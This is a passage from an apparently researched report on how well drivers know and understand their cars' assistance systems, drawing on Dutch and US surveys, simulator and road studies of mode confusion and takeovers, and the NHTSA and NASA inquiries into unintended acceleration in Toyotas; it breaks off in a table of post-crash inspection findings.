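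AEB works whether or not the driver has heard of it, so SWOV does not think this ignorance matters much for safety. But a driver who does not know that the car can brake by itself may mistake a sudden stop for a fault, and may later give an investigator a misleading account of it. Wrongly believing that the car has AEB is more obviously dangerous, because the driver may wait for braking that never comes.

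Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch road authority, has since repeated the comparison every year with a broader group of motorists. Its *Onderzoek rijtaakondersteunende systemen (ADAS) 2023* (2023) used licence plates to match 2,110 cars from model years 2017 to 2022 with a vehicle database. The last column of this table is calculated from the survey's counts.

| System | Cars that had it | Owners with it who knew | Owners without it who claimed it | Claimants who really had it |
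|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking sensors | 64% | 96% | 59% | 74% |
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | 20% | 89% | 32% | 41% |
| Lane keeping assistance (LKA) | 29% | 86% | 24% | 60% |
| FCW | 39% | 81% | 28% | 64% |
| Lane departure warning | 17% | 78% | 42% | 27% |
| AEB | 55% | 60% | 12% | 87% |

A survey that relied on what these owners said about their cars would be badly inaccurate. About 43% said they had ACC, but only 20% did according to the database. A researcher who asked the self-declared ACC owners how they liked it would hear mostly from people with something else, perhaps ordinary cruise control. Owners underreported AEB, with 38% saying they had it when 55% did.

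Some drivers whose answers contradicted the database were probably right, because it covered optional extras for only about 70% of makes and did not always distinguish ACC from ordinary cruise control. Rijkswaterstaat therefore treats the measured gap as an upper limit, but it assumes that any system listed in the database is in the car. This makes the finding that 40% of owners with AEB did not know they had it more reliable than the finding that 32% of owners without ACC said they had it.

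Owners seem to know a system better when they notice it often. Parking sensors beep every day, and a driver has to switch ACC on, while AEB may not act once in the years someone owns the car. AEB is still less well known, even though more cars now have it. The Dutch government's *Monitor Smart Mobility 2026* (2026) reports that 95% of newly sold cars have AEB, but only 58% of drivers whose car had it knew that it did. On average, drivers knew of about 75% of the systems in their cars, down from 79% a year earlier, although the database now covered about 90% of vehicles.

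### Confident and wrong

Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, asked American drivers whether their cars had ACC and LKA, and how sure they were. The researchers, from Delft University of Technology, had no public dataset linking drivers to verified equipment, so they used a catalogue from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. It lists the standard safety equipment of each model and trim (a model's equipment version). They accepted only people who owned or leased a car from model year 2021 or later whose trim came with both systems, so the correct answer to both questions was always "yes".

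Of the 2,821 people who started the questionnaire, 1,487 qualified, and their cars came from 28 makes. After a short description of each system, they said whether their car had it and rated their confidence in that answer from 1 to 5. For ACC, 17.1% wrongly said "no", compared with 29.4% for LKA. Yet they were slightly more confident about LKA, with 77.5% "very" or "fully" confident of their answer, compared with 73.4% for ACC.

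Drivers who were more confident were still right more often. Mohammad and colleagues also conclude that the most confident drivers were overconfident, particularly about LKA, but that conclusion depends on how one converts ratings on a five-point scale into an expected share of correct answers. A more reliable result is that drivers were less accurate about LKA than about ACC at every level of confidence.

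In a statistical model that allowed for differences between drivers, the odds of a correct answer about LKA were 0.39 times the odds for ACC. A driver with an 80% chance of being right about ACC (odds of 4 to 1) would have a 61% chance of being right about LKA (odds of 1.56 to 1). The Dutch figures show a smaller difference in the same direction.

The car's age made a large difference. Owners of 2021 models were right about LKA about 61% of the time, and owners of 2025 models over 90%. For ACC, the figure rose from about 80% to 94%. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that this is because newer cars have more standardised systems and clearer displays. Alternatively, more of the older cars may have been bought second-hand, so their owners never had a handover from a dealer. The statistical model has no variable for buying second-hand, so it cannot separate these explanations. Age and gender had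 no clear effect on accuracy, and all the measured factors together explained only 13% of its variation.

### First use, dashboards and dealers

Drivers who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 then saw a list of possible reasons for being sure, and the others saw a list of reasons for doubt. Both groups could tick as many reasons as they liked.

Drivers who were confident and right gave "I used it" as their reason far more often than any other, with 785 people ticking it for ACC and 787 for LKA. Many also said they understood the system, a dealer had explained it, they had read the manual or the car's feedback was clear. Drivers who were confident and wrong were less likely to mention use or a dealer, and more likely to tick "I don't know" when asked why they were sure. Drivers who were doubtful but right tended to blame confusing names and, for ACC, unclear feedback from the car. Those who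 were doubtful and wrong had often never tried the system or had received no information about it.

These gaps in information and experience tended to occur together. Among drivers who were wrong about ACC, 67% of those who ticked "no prior information" also ticked "never tried". Lack of interest also played a part, since 70% of those who said they did not need or want ACC had never tried it.

Mohammad and colleagues recommend a demonstration at delivery or a prompt from the car itself, though they say both need testing. The evidence that trying LKA once teaches owners they have it is weaker than it looks. Someone who believes the car has no LKA can hardly tick "I used it" as the reason, so the link between use and correct answers is partly built into the questions. It is also unclear whether people learn that they have a system by using it or use it because they already know. An experiment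 could settle this by giving some buyers a demonstration and others none, then questioning both groups months later.

Better feedback would more directly help drivers who were right but unsure. Mohammad and colleagues propose a page on the car's screen that lists which systems are present, with standard icons for "available", "active" and "unavailable". Any driver could check it, including someone who has borrowed or rented the car. The page would have to use names that drivers recognise, because carmakers sell similar functions under different names, such as "Smart Cruise" and "Intelligent Cruise" for ACC.

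Many buyers say that dealers tell them little about these systems. Autocar's *Quarter of motorists unhappy with ADAS as 'trust gap' widens* reports a survey by the technology firm DG Cities in which 40% of respondents said they got too little information when they bought their car. The literature review in MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which only a third of drivers had received any training from a dealership, and that training usually lasted less than ten minutes.

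MdynamiX, a German engineering company, worked with Kempten University of Applied Sciences on this assessment for the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations. Their own survey drew 13,374 responses, mostly from Germany, Austria and Denmark. Of the respondents, 57.9% had taught themselves to use the systems. Dealers had instructed 47.8% of respondents in Austria, 40.5% in Denmark and 31.3% in Germany.

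Dealer instruction was more common among Austrian drivers than German ones, but the Austrians were less satisfied with LKA and trusted it least of all the groups. Danish drivers were the most satisfied and the most trusting, and they were also the most likely to have taught themselves (67.2%). These results don't support the idea that instruction at the dealership is enough. They don't show that it fails either, because countries differ in too many other ways, and 30.6% of the Austrians had made no conscious effort to get to know the systems.

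The FIA survey measured satisfaction, trust and use, but not what owners knew, so satisfied drivers may have been misinformed. MdynamiX itself raises this possibility, because most respondents felt fairly comfortable with systems that nobody had explained to them. The survey also suggests why LKA might be less familiar than ACC. Drivers rated their trust in LKA at 2.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.76 for ACC. More of them also switched LKA off (30.7%, compared with 12.8% for ACC), and a driver who did so in the first week may have forgotten about it two years later.

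### Drivers who know that they are unsure

A yes-or-no question gives drivers no way to say they are unsure. *I don't know if I use it* (Mohammad, Calvert and Hagenzieker, 2026) reanalysed a survey of 838 drivers that offered the paper's title as an answer. For adaptive cruise control, 6.4% chose it, compared with 3.7% for lane keeping assist and 2.6% for lane departure warning. Most drivers who were unsure about lane keeping assist were also unsure about at least one other system.

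The researchers divided each group's share of the unsure drivers by its share of the whole sample to see which groups were over-represented. People who drove less than 5,000 kilometres a year were about 24% of the sample but 39% of those unsure about ACC, a ratio of 1.63. People without a car of their own and drivers under 30 were also over-represented for all three systems. The numbers are small (only 12 people without a car were unsure about ACC), so the exact ratios mean little. But the pattern is plausible, since people who drive rarely, or in cars they did not choose, have had less chance to find out.

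Drivers in this survey were most often unsure about ACC, while those in the American survey were most often wrong about LKA. The questions and samples differ, but the two results are consistent if drivers notice their uncertainty about ACC and overlook it with LKA. Drivers who are unsure about ACC may look it up, but those who are certain that their car has no LKA have no reason to check, and surveys will not count them among the people who say they do not know.

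### How far to trust the numbers

The American figures cover only cars that had both systems, so no driver could wrongly claim to have one, and a driver who said "yes" without thinking was counted as correct. The figures may therefore understate how many drivers did not know. At the extreme, if every driver who did not know had guessed "yes" or "no" with equal probability, 29.4% wrong answers about LKA would mean that 58.8% did not know. The high confidence of most respondents makes that unlikely, but the true figure could well be above 29.4%.

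Other weaknesses could make the figure too high. The catalogue lists what a trim should have, but nobody checked the individual cars. Build records linked to each car's identification number would show what equipment it had. Respondents earned £0.70 each and typically finished in just over three minutes, so some wrong answers may reflect haste.

People who answer such surveys also differ from most drivers. Mohammad and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About a third of their sample was under 35, an age group that accounts for less than a tenth of recent new-vehicle buyers in the United States. The researchers expect online volunteers to be more comfortable with technology than most drivers, which would make real awareness lower than they measured. The FIA survey reached people through motoring clubs, and its respondents drove a lot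 and had a strong interest in technology. This biases estimates of what ordinary drivers know, and the large sample of 13,374 does not remove the bias. MdynamiX counts the choice of respondents as a strength because such people know the systems.

Surveys of owners also miss other drivers. In the 2023 Dutch survey, 47% of respondents shared their car, but nearly all of them did most of their yearly driving in it. A partner who drives the car only occasionally may know much less about it, and so may someone driving a rental car.

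The largest gap in these surveys is systems that work without the driver switching them on. Mohammad and colleagues and the FIA survey covered only ACC and LKA. The Dutch survey covered 25 systems, but not anti-lock brakes or stability control. Its best evidence on such a system concerns tyre-pressure monitoring, which has been compulsory in new cars since 2012. About 15% of owners did not report having it, a figure that does not depend on an incomplete database. The surveys do not show whether ignorance of stability control is higher or lower.

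Drivers may also know that a system is present without understanding it. In 2023, the Dutch researchers tested drivers with statements about how their systems work and how to use them. On average, 47% of the answers matched what the researchers considered adequate knowledge. Drivers did worse on statements about how the systems work (40%) than on statements about how they used them (57%). Many did not know whether a system performs equally well in all weather, or wrongly assumed that it does. Even a driver who knows all of this may lose track of which mode is active while driving.

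Questions about how systems combine are rarer still. Rijkswaterstaat asked nearly 400 drivers who said they had both ACC and lane centring whether they used them together. Over 80% sometimes did, and 13% gave needing to pay less attention as a reason, although the combination still requires constant supervision. In *Monitor Smart Mobility 2026*, Dutch lorry drivers said they had so many systems on board that they could not always tell which one a warning came from. Researchers could measure what drivers know about arbitration by asking them what the car will do if they rest a foot on the accelerator while ACC is braking, then comparing the answers with the manufacturer's specification.

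## Simulator, test-track and on-road studies of drivers

Surveys record what owners believe about their cars, but researchers have to watch people drive to learn what they do when a subsystem acts, disengages or misses a hazard.

### An early lesson from anti-lock brakes

In an emergency, a driver with anti-lock brakes should press the pedal hard and hold it down, even though it pulses. Drivers may lengthen the stop by easing off because they mistake the pulsing for a fault, or by pumping the brakes out of habit because they learned to do so on ice.

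Anti-lock brakes performed well on wet test tracks, so safety officials expected crashes to fall. But at a Munich taxi company in the 1980s, cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as cars without, and observers noticed that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply. In 2009 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that the brakes had cut passenger-car crashes by about 6% but had made almost no difference to fatal ones. Fatal collisions with pedestrians had fallen, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road had risen.

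One theory was that panicked drivers braked and steered hard at the same time, and could steer off the road because a car with anti-lock brakes still responds to the steering wheel under full braking. NHTSA tested this on a track by surprising drivers with another car at an intersection. Drivers did brake and steer together, sometimes too hard, but few left the road. Crash totals alone could not show whether drivers had misunderstood the pedal, steered too much or driven faster.

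### Experiments on mode confusion

Early experiments on mode confusion in cars used adaptive cruise control (ACC). In a simulator study by Furukawa and colleagues (2003), some drivers with ACC active wrongly predicted that the car would not accelerate. Degani made much the same mistake with ordinary cruise control on the exit ramp. Kim (2024) reviews that simulator study and later work in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*.

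Feldhütter and colleagues (2018) found that drivers made more mode errors when a car shifted between partial automation and Level 3 than when it had only one automated mode. This suggests that offering fewer modes would reduce errors. The way a car groups its functions also matters. Eom and Lee (2022) compared two sets of controls for a simulated Level 3 car. With one set, drivers moved the automation up or down a level at a time, and with the other they switched steering and speed control on and off separately. Mode confusion was twice as common with the levels. A likely reason is that drivers had to remember which functions each level included, which they didn't have to do with separate controls.

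Kim tested two dashboards on a public highway in Gothenburg in September 2022. Sixteen drivers each spent about 45 minutes in a modified Volvo XC90. They could use Level 2 automation almost whenever they liked, and on some stretches the car offered Level 3, though a person hidden in the back seat was actually driving. This method, called *Wizard of Oz*, lets researchers test automation that is not yet ready for the road.

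The sparse dashboard used colours and icons and left out anything the driver did not need at that moment. The detailed one showed a picture of the car, the active functions and short written instructions. Every driver used both. The table gives the number of errors that Kim and two colleagues observed.

| Error | Sparse dashboard | Detailed dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to take control back from Level 3 | 16 | 3 |
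| Failed to switch on Level 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Switched off Level 2 by accident | 4 | 2 |
| Took hands off the wheel in Level 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in Level 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Mistook the mode after taking control back | 0 | 3 |

Drivers had to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel to take control back from Level 3 automation. The sparse dashboard displayed only "please take over", and many drivers gripped the wheel instead or pressed the buttons too briefly. There were far fewer failures with the detailed dashboard, which added an instruction to press and hold the buttons.

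The extra detail did not help drivers know which mode they were in. The last three rows of the table add up to 11 incidents with the sparse dashboard and 15 with the detailed one, a difference too small to show which was better. Kim also doubts that the dashboard caused the three mistakes after Level 3. The car always went back to manual driving, but two of these drivers had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before. A more predictable rule for which mode follows Level 3 might have helped them more than a better dashboard.

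The drivers who switched off Level 2 by accident had pressed the brake or held down the accelerator. They eventually noticed that the system was off but did not know why. One driver suspected their own actions but could not tell which one was responsible: "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to."

Other experiments support the view that displays have a limited effect on mode confusion. Monsaingeon and colleagues (2021) gave drivers of a Level 2 car either a picture of the surrounding road scene or information on the state of the automation. The picture helped drivers understand what the system could do, but some drivers were confused about the mode with either display. In a road study by Wilson and colleagues (2020), a driver accidentally switched off the automation and did not notice, despite a sound and a visual signal.

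### Silent failures in the simulator

A simulator also lets researchers make automation fail without endangering anyone. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments with silent failures. Louw and colleagues found that when lane keeping failed silently, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found that drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually.

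In their own experiment, published in April 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a display could help drivers catch such failures. Forty-eight drivers sat in a motion simulator while an automated car took them round a city. Six times, the car failed to respond to a hazard and gave no warning. Three of the hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and the others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle.

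The display overlaid information on the road ahead, as a projector aimed at the windscreen might. Wang and colleagues compared four versions, with twelve drivers in each group:

- no added information
- coloured boxes around the objects that the car had detected
- a green line along the path that the car planned to take over the next three to five seconds
- both the boxes and the line

If the car missed a pedestrian, the display showed no box around them or showed the green line running straight through them. It gave no alarm, so the driver had to notice the missing box or the wrong line.

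Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events in the analysis, on average about 1.1 seconds before the available time ran out. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 15 metres in 1.1 seconds. The type of display made no statistically significant difference to how often drivers took over, but they were much less likely to do so in the dark. In the statistical model, a driver with a 95% chance of taking over by day would have had only about a 56% chance at night, other things being equal. Drivers took over about a second earlier when the hazard was in plain view.

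Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware of the situation. They split the effect into two steps, from display to awareness and from awareness to takeover, and multiplied the two. For the boxes:

0.84 (display to awareness) × 0.51 (awareness to takeover) ≈ 0.43

This indirect effect was statistically significant for all three displays, and largest for the boxes. The remaining direct effects were not significant.

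The second step is the weak one because drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had ended. A driver who had just braked for a pedestrian might well report more awareness than one who had just hit a pedestrian. Successful takeovers could therefore have raised the awareness ratings, rather than greater awareness making takeovers more successful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. They also report lower awareness at night in their results but describe it as higher in their discussion.

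The researchers calculated that the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so its failure to find a direct effect is not strong evidence that displays are useless.

Several features of the experiment probably made the task easier than it would be on the road. Drivers practised on one silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive, so they had reason to expect failures. The oldest driver was 42. The simulator paused as soon as the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way down, so nobody had to steer round the pedestrian. Even so, drivers failed to take over in about 15% of events.

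### Watching drivers on public roads

In *Discovering driver-vehicle coordination problems in future automated control systems*, Banks and Stanton (2015) had two drivers try a prototype that combined ACC with lane keeping on 16 miles of the A46 in England. Both had advanced driver training and talked aloud as they drove. One, who was new to the system, missed the lines on the display and believed the system was on when it was off. The other, who had used it for hours the week before, became anxious when it did something unexpected ("What happened there?").

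Banks and Stanton point out that both drives looked flawless to an observer, and that only the commentary revealed the problems. In a crash investigation, a video of the driver may therefore show nothing unusual even if the driver was mistaken about which mode the car was in.

They also suggest that mode errors should fade as drivers learn the system, while automation surprises should trouble experienced drivers more, because they have firmer expectations. This is a hypothesis based on one driver of each kind, and later evidence supports it only in part. Accidental switch-offs came early in the trials by Wilson and colleagues, as one would expect if drivers learn. But the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who recorded six months of driving a Tesla Model S, kept experiencing mode confusion. According to Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Who's in charge?*, Endsley described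 several cases in which the mode changed without clear feedback.

Endsley's record shows that expertise on the subject and months of practice are not enough to prevent such confusion, but it covers only one driver, so it can't show how common the confusion is. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues suggest in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?* that software updates were partly to blame, because they kept making small changes to how the car behaved.

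Banks and colleagues filmed 12 drivers, who each spent about 40 minutes on Warwickshire roads in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation. A safety driver sat beside them. Four of the drivers were confused about the mode, five times in all, each time thinking Autopilot was on when it was off. One tried to switch it on, let go of the wheel and only then noticed that the display still showed manual driving.

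Another driver wanted to see whether Autopilot would take an exit, and kept both hands just off the wheel in case it did not. A slight touch switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing, and for a moment neither the driver nor Autopilot was steering. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said "Don't worry, I had a handle on it". If the car had crashed in that moment, the driver would probably have believed that Autopilot was steering and told investigators so.

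Eleven of the 12 drivers went long enough without touching the wheel to trigger a warning. At the time, Autopilot displayed a message after 60 seconds and added a sound 15 seconds later. There were 20 messages and 7 sounds, which gives the total that Banks and colleagues report:

20 × 60 s + 7 × 15 s = 1,305 s, or 21.75 minutes

That is out of roughly eight hours of driving. The true figure must be higher, because this method misses every hands-free period shorter than a minute.

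Hands-free driving does not prove mode confusion, however. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who texts while using a Level 2 system. The driver may believe that the car is in a mode that allows texting, which is confusion, or may know that it is not and text anyway, which is misuse. Both look the same on camera. A confused driver may also do the right thing by luck. Plum and Shi know of no standard way to measure mode awareness, and they recommend combining several measures. Of the 11 times that drivers in Gothenburg took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, two seemed to be deliberate tests, and the other nine could have been either confusion or misuse.

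Habits also change over weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, studied 20 drivers for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with ACC and ten a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation, according to Hagerty's *Study highlights the dangers of partially autonomous cars*. At first their behaviour changed little. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month with Pilot Assist, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Few people let go of the wheel in manual driving, so even 12 times as often may still be rare. The change over the month is more worrying, because a 40-minute study would miss it.

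### Evidence that drivers stay alert

Some of the road evidence is encouraging. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements in everyday driving. Reviewers identified 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated them or responded in time. The study concludes that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", although they used Autopilot for more than a third of their miles.

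This is much more driving than any of the small road studies observed, and the drivers had no experimenter beside them. But the sample includes only occasions when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver should have stepped in but didn't, and no harm resulted, Autopilot would have stayed on and the incident would not be in the sample.

InsideEVs describes an analysis of 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off themselves. Drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, but the researchers did not think this was enough to call the system unsafe. A driver may look away more often and still look back in time whenever the road becomes difficult. The remaining danger is a failure on an easy stretch of road, where nothing prompts the driver to look up.

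### Who drivers think is responsible

A driver can know which mode is active and still be wrong about what they must do in it. Novakazi and colleagues, at Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, studied this in the San Francisco Bay Area in June 2019. Twenty people drove for about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic in a car that offered Level 2 and, in dense traffic, Level 4. As in Gothenburg, a hidden driver did the Level 4 driving. Before setting off, the participants received spoken and written explanations of both systems, including who was responsible in each.

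In interviews afterwards, only two of the 20 participants correctly said that the driver was responsible in Level 2 and the car in Level 4. Most of the others felt responsible in both modes, a misunderstanding of Level 4 that makes drivers more careful than necessary. It is dangerous for drivers to feel relieved of responsibility in Level 2, and some participants came close to this because they found the steering so good that they did not think they needed to intervene.

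Novakazi and colleagues conclude that drivers judge their responsibility partly by how much control they feel they have. The more the car did, the less responsible they generally felt. This creates a trade-off for designers of Level 2 systems, because smoother steering makes the system more pleasant to use but the driver's role harder to feel. An icon reminded drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but many overlooked it until a chime sounded.

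The drivers' other reasons had little to do with the technology. Ten drivers felt responsible in Level 4 because they were sitting in the driver's seat, and four because they could switch the system on and off. Better displays may not change these beliefs, which concern morality and law as much as the car.

Banks and colleagues go further and argue that people are so poor at prolonged monitoring that the task Level 2 gives drivers is impossible, which makes "driver error" a design error. In their view, the driver should keep control of either steering or speed, or the car should take over completely, as in Level 4. This would remove the mode that drivers most often misjudge. Their case rests mainly on laboratory research on vigilance, because they observed lapses but no harm in their own study. The Massachusetts results count against calling the task impossible, at least for the owners in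 that sample.

### Seat belts, names and training

Unlike an icon, a signal that drivers can feel works wherever they are looking. In Gothenburg, the car tightened the driver's seat belt slightly when it was time to take over from Level 3, and five of the 16 drivers mentioned this as a helpful reminder. The belt tightened with both dashboards, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped. It also did not prevent the 16 failed takeovers with the sparse dashboard, in which the drivers noticed the request but then did the wrong thing.

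Touch can also mislead drivers. Some of the drivers in California felt through the steering wheel that the car was competing with them for control, and took this as a sign that they could disengage. A signal that drivers welcome in a 45-minute trial may also irritate them after a year. Kim cites research in which warnings that combine sight, sound and touch became annoying after long exposure.

*FenderBender's Tesla Drivers Confused by Autopilot Mode* (2019) reports a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five names for Level 2 systems, including Autopilot, Super Cruise and ProPilot Assist. The survey found that names can mislead drivers about how attentive they need to be. Such a survey measures first impressions, but owners also learn from using the car, so the name probably matters most to people who have just bought the car or are borrowing it.

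The main finding about training from the road studies is that a short briefing is not enough. Drivers in Warwickshire, California and Gothenburg all received one, and many still made basic mistakes. In Gothenburg, 10 of the 16 drivers pressed the buttons for Level 3 too briefly, although the researchers had just explained how to do it. Six of the 10 made the mistake only once, so a few minutes of supervised practice might have taught them more than the explanation did. None of these studies compared trained drivers with untrained ones.

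### Whether to show drivers more

The case for showing drivers more is that they can't correct a failure they can't see. Without boxes on the windscreen, a driver can't tell that the car has missed a pedestrian until it fails to slow down. Wang and colleagues found that drivers with the boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher, on a scale up to 7, than drivers with no added information. In Gothenburg, four drivers said they valued seeing the vehicles and lane markings the car had detected. One of them said the car might already have detected a passing vehicle, but "I have no idea".

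One objection to giving drivers more information is that it takes more of their attention. Drivers who had both the boxes and the green line reported lower awareness than those who had only the boxes. Some of the Gothenburg drivers complained that they had no time to read the text during a takeover. Banks and colleagues also noticed that drivers who watch the road carefully, as they should, look at the dashboard less and so know less about which mode the car is in.

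The more serious objection is that these displays may make drivers trust the car too much. The green line raised drivers' trust by about 16 points, and the line with the boxes by about 21, in an experiment where ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed to respond to a hazard. Increasing trust in a car that keeps failing to respond to pedestrians does not obviously make driving safer. Wang and colleagues treat the added trust as a benefit, and Kim likewise counts greater trust and acceptance as a success in simulator experiments.

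SWOV's *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?* sets a better standard, that trust should match what the car can do. Drivers who trust the car too much use it carelessly, and those who trust it too little switch off something that might have helped them. One of the Warwickshire drivers, for example, stopped using Autopilot for the rest of a trip after it gave a collision warning for a car that was waiting in a turning lane and posed no danger.

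Current evidence best supports displays that give a short instruction when the driver has to act. Boxes around detected objects are promising, but nobody has shown that they lead directly to more takeovers. The case for displaying the planned path is weaker, because doing so raised trust without clearly raising awareness.

### What simulators and small samples cannot show

In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared takeovers in a simulator and on the road, and noted that most research on driving automation had taken place in laboratories or on closed tracks. Drivers in a simulator may take risks that they would avoid in traffic, because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone. They may also be more alert than usual, because they know that the researchers have planned something. These biases work in opposite directions, and their net effect probably varies between experiments.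 Simulators are therefore better for comparing two displays than for estimating how often drivers will miss a failure on real roads.

Road studies have real traffic but few drivers. In Warwickshire, four of the 12 drivers (33%) were confused about the mode. If they had been a random sample of all drivers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 65%. For the two of 20 Californians who placed responsibility correctly, the range is about 1% to 32%. But the drivers were volunteers rather than a random sample, and they usually had a researcher in the next seat who could step in.

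Another weakness of Wizard of Oz studies is that the hidden human driver does not make the mistakes that software makes. The studies can show whether participants understand a mode, but not how they would respond when real software misreads a lane marking or brakes needlessly for a bridge.

Nearly all of this research also concerns systems that drivers switch on themselves. The researchers asked whether drivers knew that ACC or lane centring was active, not whether they could tell which subsystem had just slowed the car. Researchers could test that quite easily in a simulator by braking the car through ACC, automatic emergency braking or energy recovery, asking drivers which one had acted, and comparing the answers with the simulator's log. The results would indicate how much weight investigators should give to a driver's account of a car that slowed down or sped up by itself.

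## Inquiries into unexplained acceleration

Drivers sometimes report that a car sped up by itself, but the car's data show that the accelerator pedal was pressed. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, defines *unintended acceleration* as any acceleration that the driver did not purposely cause. This includes acceleration caused by an electronic fault, a trapped pedal or *pedal error*, in which a driver presses the accelerator while meaning to brake. A driver who makes this mistake can sincerely believe that they pressed the brake.

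### Toyota's floor mats and sticking pedals

Toyota began fitting the Camry with an electronic throttle in the 2002 model year. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes eight investigations that the agency opened between 2003 and 2009 into unintended acceleration in Toyotas. In 2004, NHTSA engineers looked for a fault in the electronic throttle and closed the case after about four months without finding one. News of that investigation prompted many more complaints, including some about models without an electronic throttle.

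Complaints about the 2007 Lexus ES350 followed a different pattern. Drivers said they had pressed the accelerator on purpose, for example to overtake, and the car had stayed at full power after they lifted their foot. A loose rubber floor mat was trapping the pedal. Some of these cars kept going at high speed for several minutes, apparently because the drivers did not know how to shift to neutral or stop an engine that had a start button instead of a key.

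On August 28, 2009, a Lexus that a dealer had lent to a customer was in a fatal crash near San Diego. Its floor mat belonged to a different model, and the fire after the crash had fused the mat to the accelerator pedal. Three days earlier, another customer had complained that the same car had accelerated until they pulled the pedal free. Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to change the pedals, then another 1.1 million. A separate recall of about 2.3 million vehicles dealt with pedals that stuck or returned slowly because of internal friction. The Department of Transportation fined Toyota nearly $16.4 million for reporting the problems late, according to Edmunds.

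These faults were mechanical and did not match most of the complaints. Drivers typically complained that the car surged while they were parking and that the brakes seemed not to work. Many people suspected the electronics.

The number of complaints is poor evidence for or against a vehicle fault. By the end of 2010, NHTSA had received 75 complaints about fatal crashes, covering 93 deaths, but 64 of the 75 had arrived since the big recall of October 2009, some of them years after the crash. Only 21 contained a specific allegation that the car had accelerated against the driver's wishes. NHTSA believed that a vehicle fault had caused only one of these crashes and one other that nobody had reported to it.

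### What NASA examined

In 2010 NHTSA asked engineers at NASA whether Toyota's electronic throttle could open by itself. They concentrated on the 2005 Camry. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) reports that the team had access to the drawings, the designers, more than 280,000 lines of source code, and six cars whose owners had complained of unintended acceleration. The engineers exposed these cars to electromagnetic interference well above certification levels, which made some engines slow down or stall but never made one speed up.

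NASA looked mainly for failures that could open the throttle without storing a fault code, because owners' cars typically had no stored codes. It found two such failures that were possible in theory.

One involved the pedal's two sensors, whose voltages the engine computer compares. If they disagree, the computer stores a code and goes into a "limp home" mode, which limits the throttle and closes it when the driver brakes. To escape detection, two electrical faults would have to produce a pair of voltages that looked like a real press of the pedal. NASA found one of these faults in a pedal from an owner's car, where a *tin whisker*, a hair-thin conductive crystal that can grow from tin plating, had joined the two signals. When the engineers reproduced this short circuit in a Camry, the car could become jumpy and, after a restart, reach full throttle without the brake closing it. But the throttle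 always closed when the driver released the accelerator, so runaway acceleration would still have needed a second, very specific fault.

NHTSA had a good argument against blaming unexplained acceleration on undetected faults in the pedal signals. Faults escape the computer's checks only if they fall within a narrow range of electrical resistance, so for each undetected fault there should be many that fall outside the range and store a code. Warranty records for 3.4 million Camrys contained only 404 claims with codes for the pedal signals. If one such fault in a thousand escaped detection, a rate chosen only for illustration, those 404 claims would imply fewer than one undetected fault. Yet more than half of the 831 Camry complaints described large, unexplained throttle openings.

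The other possible failure was a malfunction in the main processor that would open the throttle, keep the fuel and ignition working, and go undetected by the monitoring system. NASA found no way for the code to cause it. The argument from warranty records is much weaker here, because a software failure that also disabled the fault checks would leave no fault codes to count. The team also could not observe the inner workings of the engine computer during tests, and it did not study faults in signal timing.

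Road testing could not have filled this gap. NASA estimated that unintended acceleration was reported about once per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota said it had tested complete vehicles for 35 million miles between 2005 and 2010. At NASA's rate, the expected number of events over that distance is 0.025 (35 million / 1.4 billion). Even if owners reported only one event in ten, the expected number would be 0.25.

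NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings. It added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system", since no reasonable amount of testing can show that such complex software has no errors. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this caveat when he announced, as quoted by IEEE Spectrum, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a firm critical of both reports, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the agencies had reached their conclusions.

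### The evidence for pedal error

In 2010 NHTSA also inspected 58 Toyotas after crashes blamed on unintended acceleration, using new equipment to read their event data recorders (EDRs).

| Finding | Inspections |
|---|---|
| Pedal error most likely | 39 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Not a case of unintended acceleration | 12 |
| No usable EDR data | 6 |

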